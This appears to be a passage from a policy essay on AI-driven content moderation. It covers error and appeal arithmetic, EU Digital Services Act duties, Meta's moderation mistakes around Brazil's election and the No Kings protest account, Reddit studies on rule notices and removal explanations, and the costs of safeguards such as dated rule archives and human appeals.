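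AI reviewers can make fewer mistakes than human reviewers and still leave more people wrongly locked out, if appeals correct a smaller share of those mistakes. Suppose, with invented figures, that human reviewers wrongly ban 10,000 accounts a month and human appeals restore half of them, leaving 5,000 people locked out. AI reviewers that make 13% fewer mistakes would wrongly ban 8,700. If automated appeals restore only a quarter of those, about 6,500 people remain locked out. Meta's comparison covers only the initial decisions, not the appeals.

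The Hansons live in the EU, so they should have had better protection than most users. If software alone rejected their appeal, the rejection breached Article 20(6) of the Digital Services Act. Article 21 also entitled them to go to an outside dispute body, whatever Meta's message said about further review.

That autumn Meta's systems made mistakes that affected elections. Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway*, describes how the campaign of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, complained to the country's electoral court on 10 October. The campaign said that Meta had restricted sharing of some of his posts, and that automatic translation had changed a description of his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro, from "future prisoner" to "future president". Meta blamed technical errors and denied favouring either side. Bolsonaro's campaign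 later said that Meta had treated it unfairly too.

On 17 October Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest coalition, for about 90 minutes during a national day of action. That day a Meta spokesman blamed an unusually high rate of posting and sharing. The next day he said that security systems had detected an AI tool reading profiles and posts. If Meta had sent the first explanation as a notice when it suspended the account, it would have met a requirement to give reasons, but the reason would have been wrong by Meta's later account. Meta also blamed its systems for restrictions on a Florida Senate candidate.

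None of these complaints is about a rule change. Fraud and child exploitation were forbidden long before 2026, and the protest coalition's account went down because a security system misclassified it. Meta could have made the same mistakes without changing its policies. But slower rule changes would have helped the YouTube creators, because the new wording itself put their videos at risk.

Press reports rarely distinguish between a changed rule, a changed model, and a mistake made under the same rule and model, partly because users who receive a vague notice can't tell which one affected them. With very little extra work, platforms could show users whether the rule had changed by including in each notice the date of the rule version and the date the rule last changed.

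### What notices and reasons achieve

In a study published in 2019, J. Nathan Matias tested the effect of notice in Reddit's science community, which had about 13 million subscribers. Matias placed an announcement of the community's rules at the top of some of 2,190 discussions, chosen at random. Newcomers' comments in those discussions were more than eight percentage points more likely to comply with the rules than in the others, and newcomers took part 70% more on average.

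Because discussions were randomly assigned to have the announcement, friendlier topics or better-behaved users do not explain the difference. The experiment supports showing people the current rule when they are about to post, as defenders of fast revision propose. A platform could update such a notice daily. But the community's rules stayed the same during the experiment, and Matias measured compliance and participation, not whether people thought the moderators had a right to rule.

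Extra participation also gives moderators more work. Suppose newcomers post 100 comments in a discussion and 40 break the rules. With the announcement, they might post 170, of which 32%, or about 54, break the rules. The share of rule-breaking comments falls, but moderators have about 14 more to remove.

The evidence for explaining removals is weaker, though the studies are much larger. Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019), in *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, analysed 32 million Reddit posts and found that users who received an explanation for a removal had lower odds of having a later post removed. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots. However, moderators chose who received explanations, and may have mainly chosen people who seemed likely to learn.

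In a companion survey, Jhaver and colleagues questioned 907 Reddit users a few hours after moderators had removed their posts. Only 18% agreed that the removal was appropriate, and 37% did not understand why it had happened. Those who had read the community's guidelines or received an explanation were more likely to call the removal fair and to say they would post again. Most of the experiments on algorithms and fairness used bystanders, but this survey found the same pattern among people whose own posts had just been removed. Part of the link with reading guidelines may exist because people who read them are already more inclined to respect them.

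An explanation also teaches users how to follow a rule in future, but that guidance is useful only until the rule changes. If a user learns on Monday why a post was removed and staff rewrite the rule on Thursday, the guidance lasts three days. Jhaver and colleagues studied communities with fairly settled rules, so their results probably overstate the effect of explanations on a platform that edits its rules weekly. An explanation might still make users feel better treated, which matters for perceived legitimacy.

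### What the safeguards would cost

A dated public archive of every rule version would delay each edit by only seconds, because software could publish the new text the moment it takes effect. One objection is that publishing the full prompt helps people evade it. To address this, a platform could publish the general rule at once and the sensitive details a month later. On the first day, it could also release a digital fingerprint of the full text, which is a short code calculated from the text that would change if anyone altered a single letter. Outsiders could later use the fingerprint to confirm that the platform had not changed the text since that day.

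If the platform judged each post by the rule in force when it was written, the new rule could still apply to new posts without delay. But older jokes with the nickname would stay up, which members of the religious group could reasonably resent. It would be better for the platform to remove old posts under the new wording and decide strikes, suspensions and lost income under the old wording. This requires a second check by the model, but only for posts that are older than the latest edit to the rule and carry a penalty.

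A waiting period delays enforcement of changes that are not urgent. If people use the nickname in 500 posts a day, a 15-day wait leaves 7,500 of them up. The wait does far less harm for a change to the rules on satire, or one like YouTube's on inauthentic videos. At the pace of changes Decode Democracy counted for Facebook, 15 days' notice for each would leave users with about three pending changes at any time. A platform could combine them into one monthly announcement.

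Deciding what is urgent is difficult. Companies can't add to the closed list in the platform-to-business Regulation, which is an advantage, but the list covers threats to security and commerce and leaves out a wave of abuse against a minority. A general platform would need a wider list that included imminent danger to people and organised harassment. Someone outside the team that writes the rules would also need to check how often staff use the list.

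Expiry dates on emergency rules create review work later, and that work can accumulate. If a platform makes six emergency rules a month and renews each one every 28 days, it will have roughly 72 renewals a month by the end of a year, and reviewers will start to approve them without much scrutiny. Limiting each rule to one renewal would prevent this. After that, the team would have to propose the rule through the ordinary route, with notice, or let it expire.

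Human appeal doesn't slow rule changes either, but it takes staff. If a platform removes 100,000 posts a day and 3% of authors appeal, reviewing those 3,000 appeals at ten minutes each would occupy about 63 people, far fewer than a proper review of every removal would need. In 2020 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, asked for automated moderation to be transparent and easy to appeal (York and McSherry, 2026, *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*). Human appeals mainly correct enforcement errors. A reviewer who checks a joke posted at nine o'clock against wording introduced at eleven will uphold the removal, which is correct under the new wording.

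Appeals therefore depend on a dated archive of the rules. EU users have at least six months to complain, and in that time a rule that changes weekly goes through about 26 versions. Without the archive, the reviewer cannot know which version to apply. The human supervision that the law requires could also amount to a five-second glance. The reversal figures required by Article 15 are a partial check on this. If a platform's own staff overturn almost nothing while outside bodies overturn many of the same decisions, the human appeal is a formality.

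Outside review is the slowest safeguard if it has to come before a rule takes effect, but a platform can act at once and have its decision reviewed later. That review can take months. The Oversight Board ruled on posts from the 2024 British riots in April 2025, and the EU's dispute bodies may take up to 180 days in complex cases. A rule edited weekly would have changed many times by then.

Brazil's electoral court was much quicker. It received Lula's complaint on 10 October and by 15 October had ordered Meta to treat both candidates equally or be fined about $98,000 a day. Meta then promised measures including human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts. Prosecutors told the court that Meta had still not complied fully, and by early November the court had not decided on a fine. Still, the court, with a deadline and the power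 to fine, obtained a promise of human attention faster than 60,000 signatures had. It had only two campaigns to protect before a fixed election date. No regulator could give the same attention to every deleted account, but one could give it to a small, defined group, such as candidates in the last weeks before a vote or people who earn their living on the platform.
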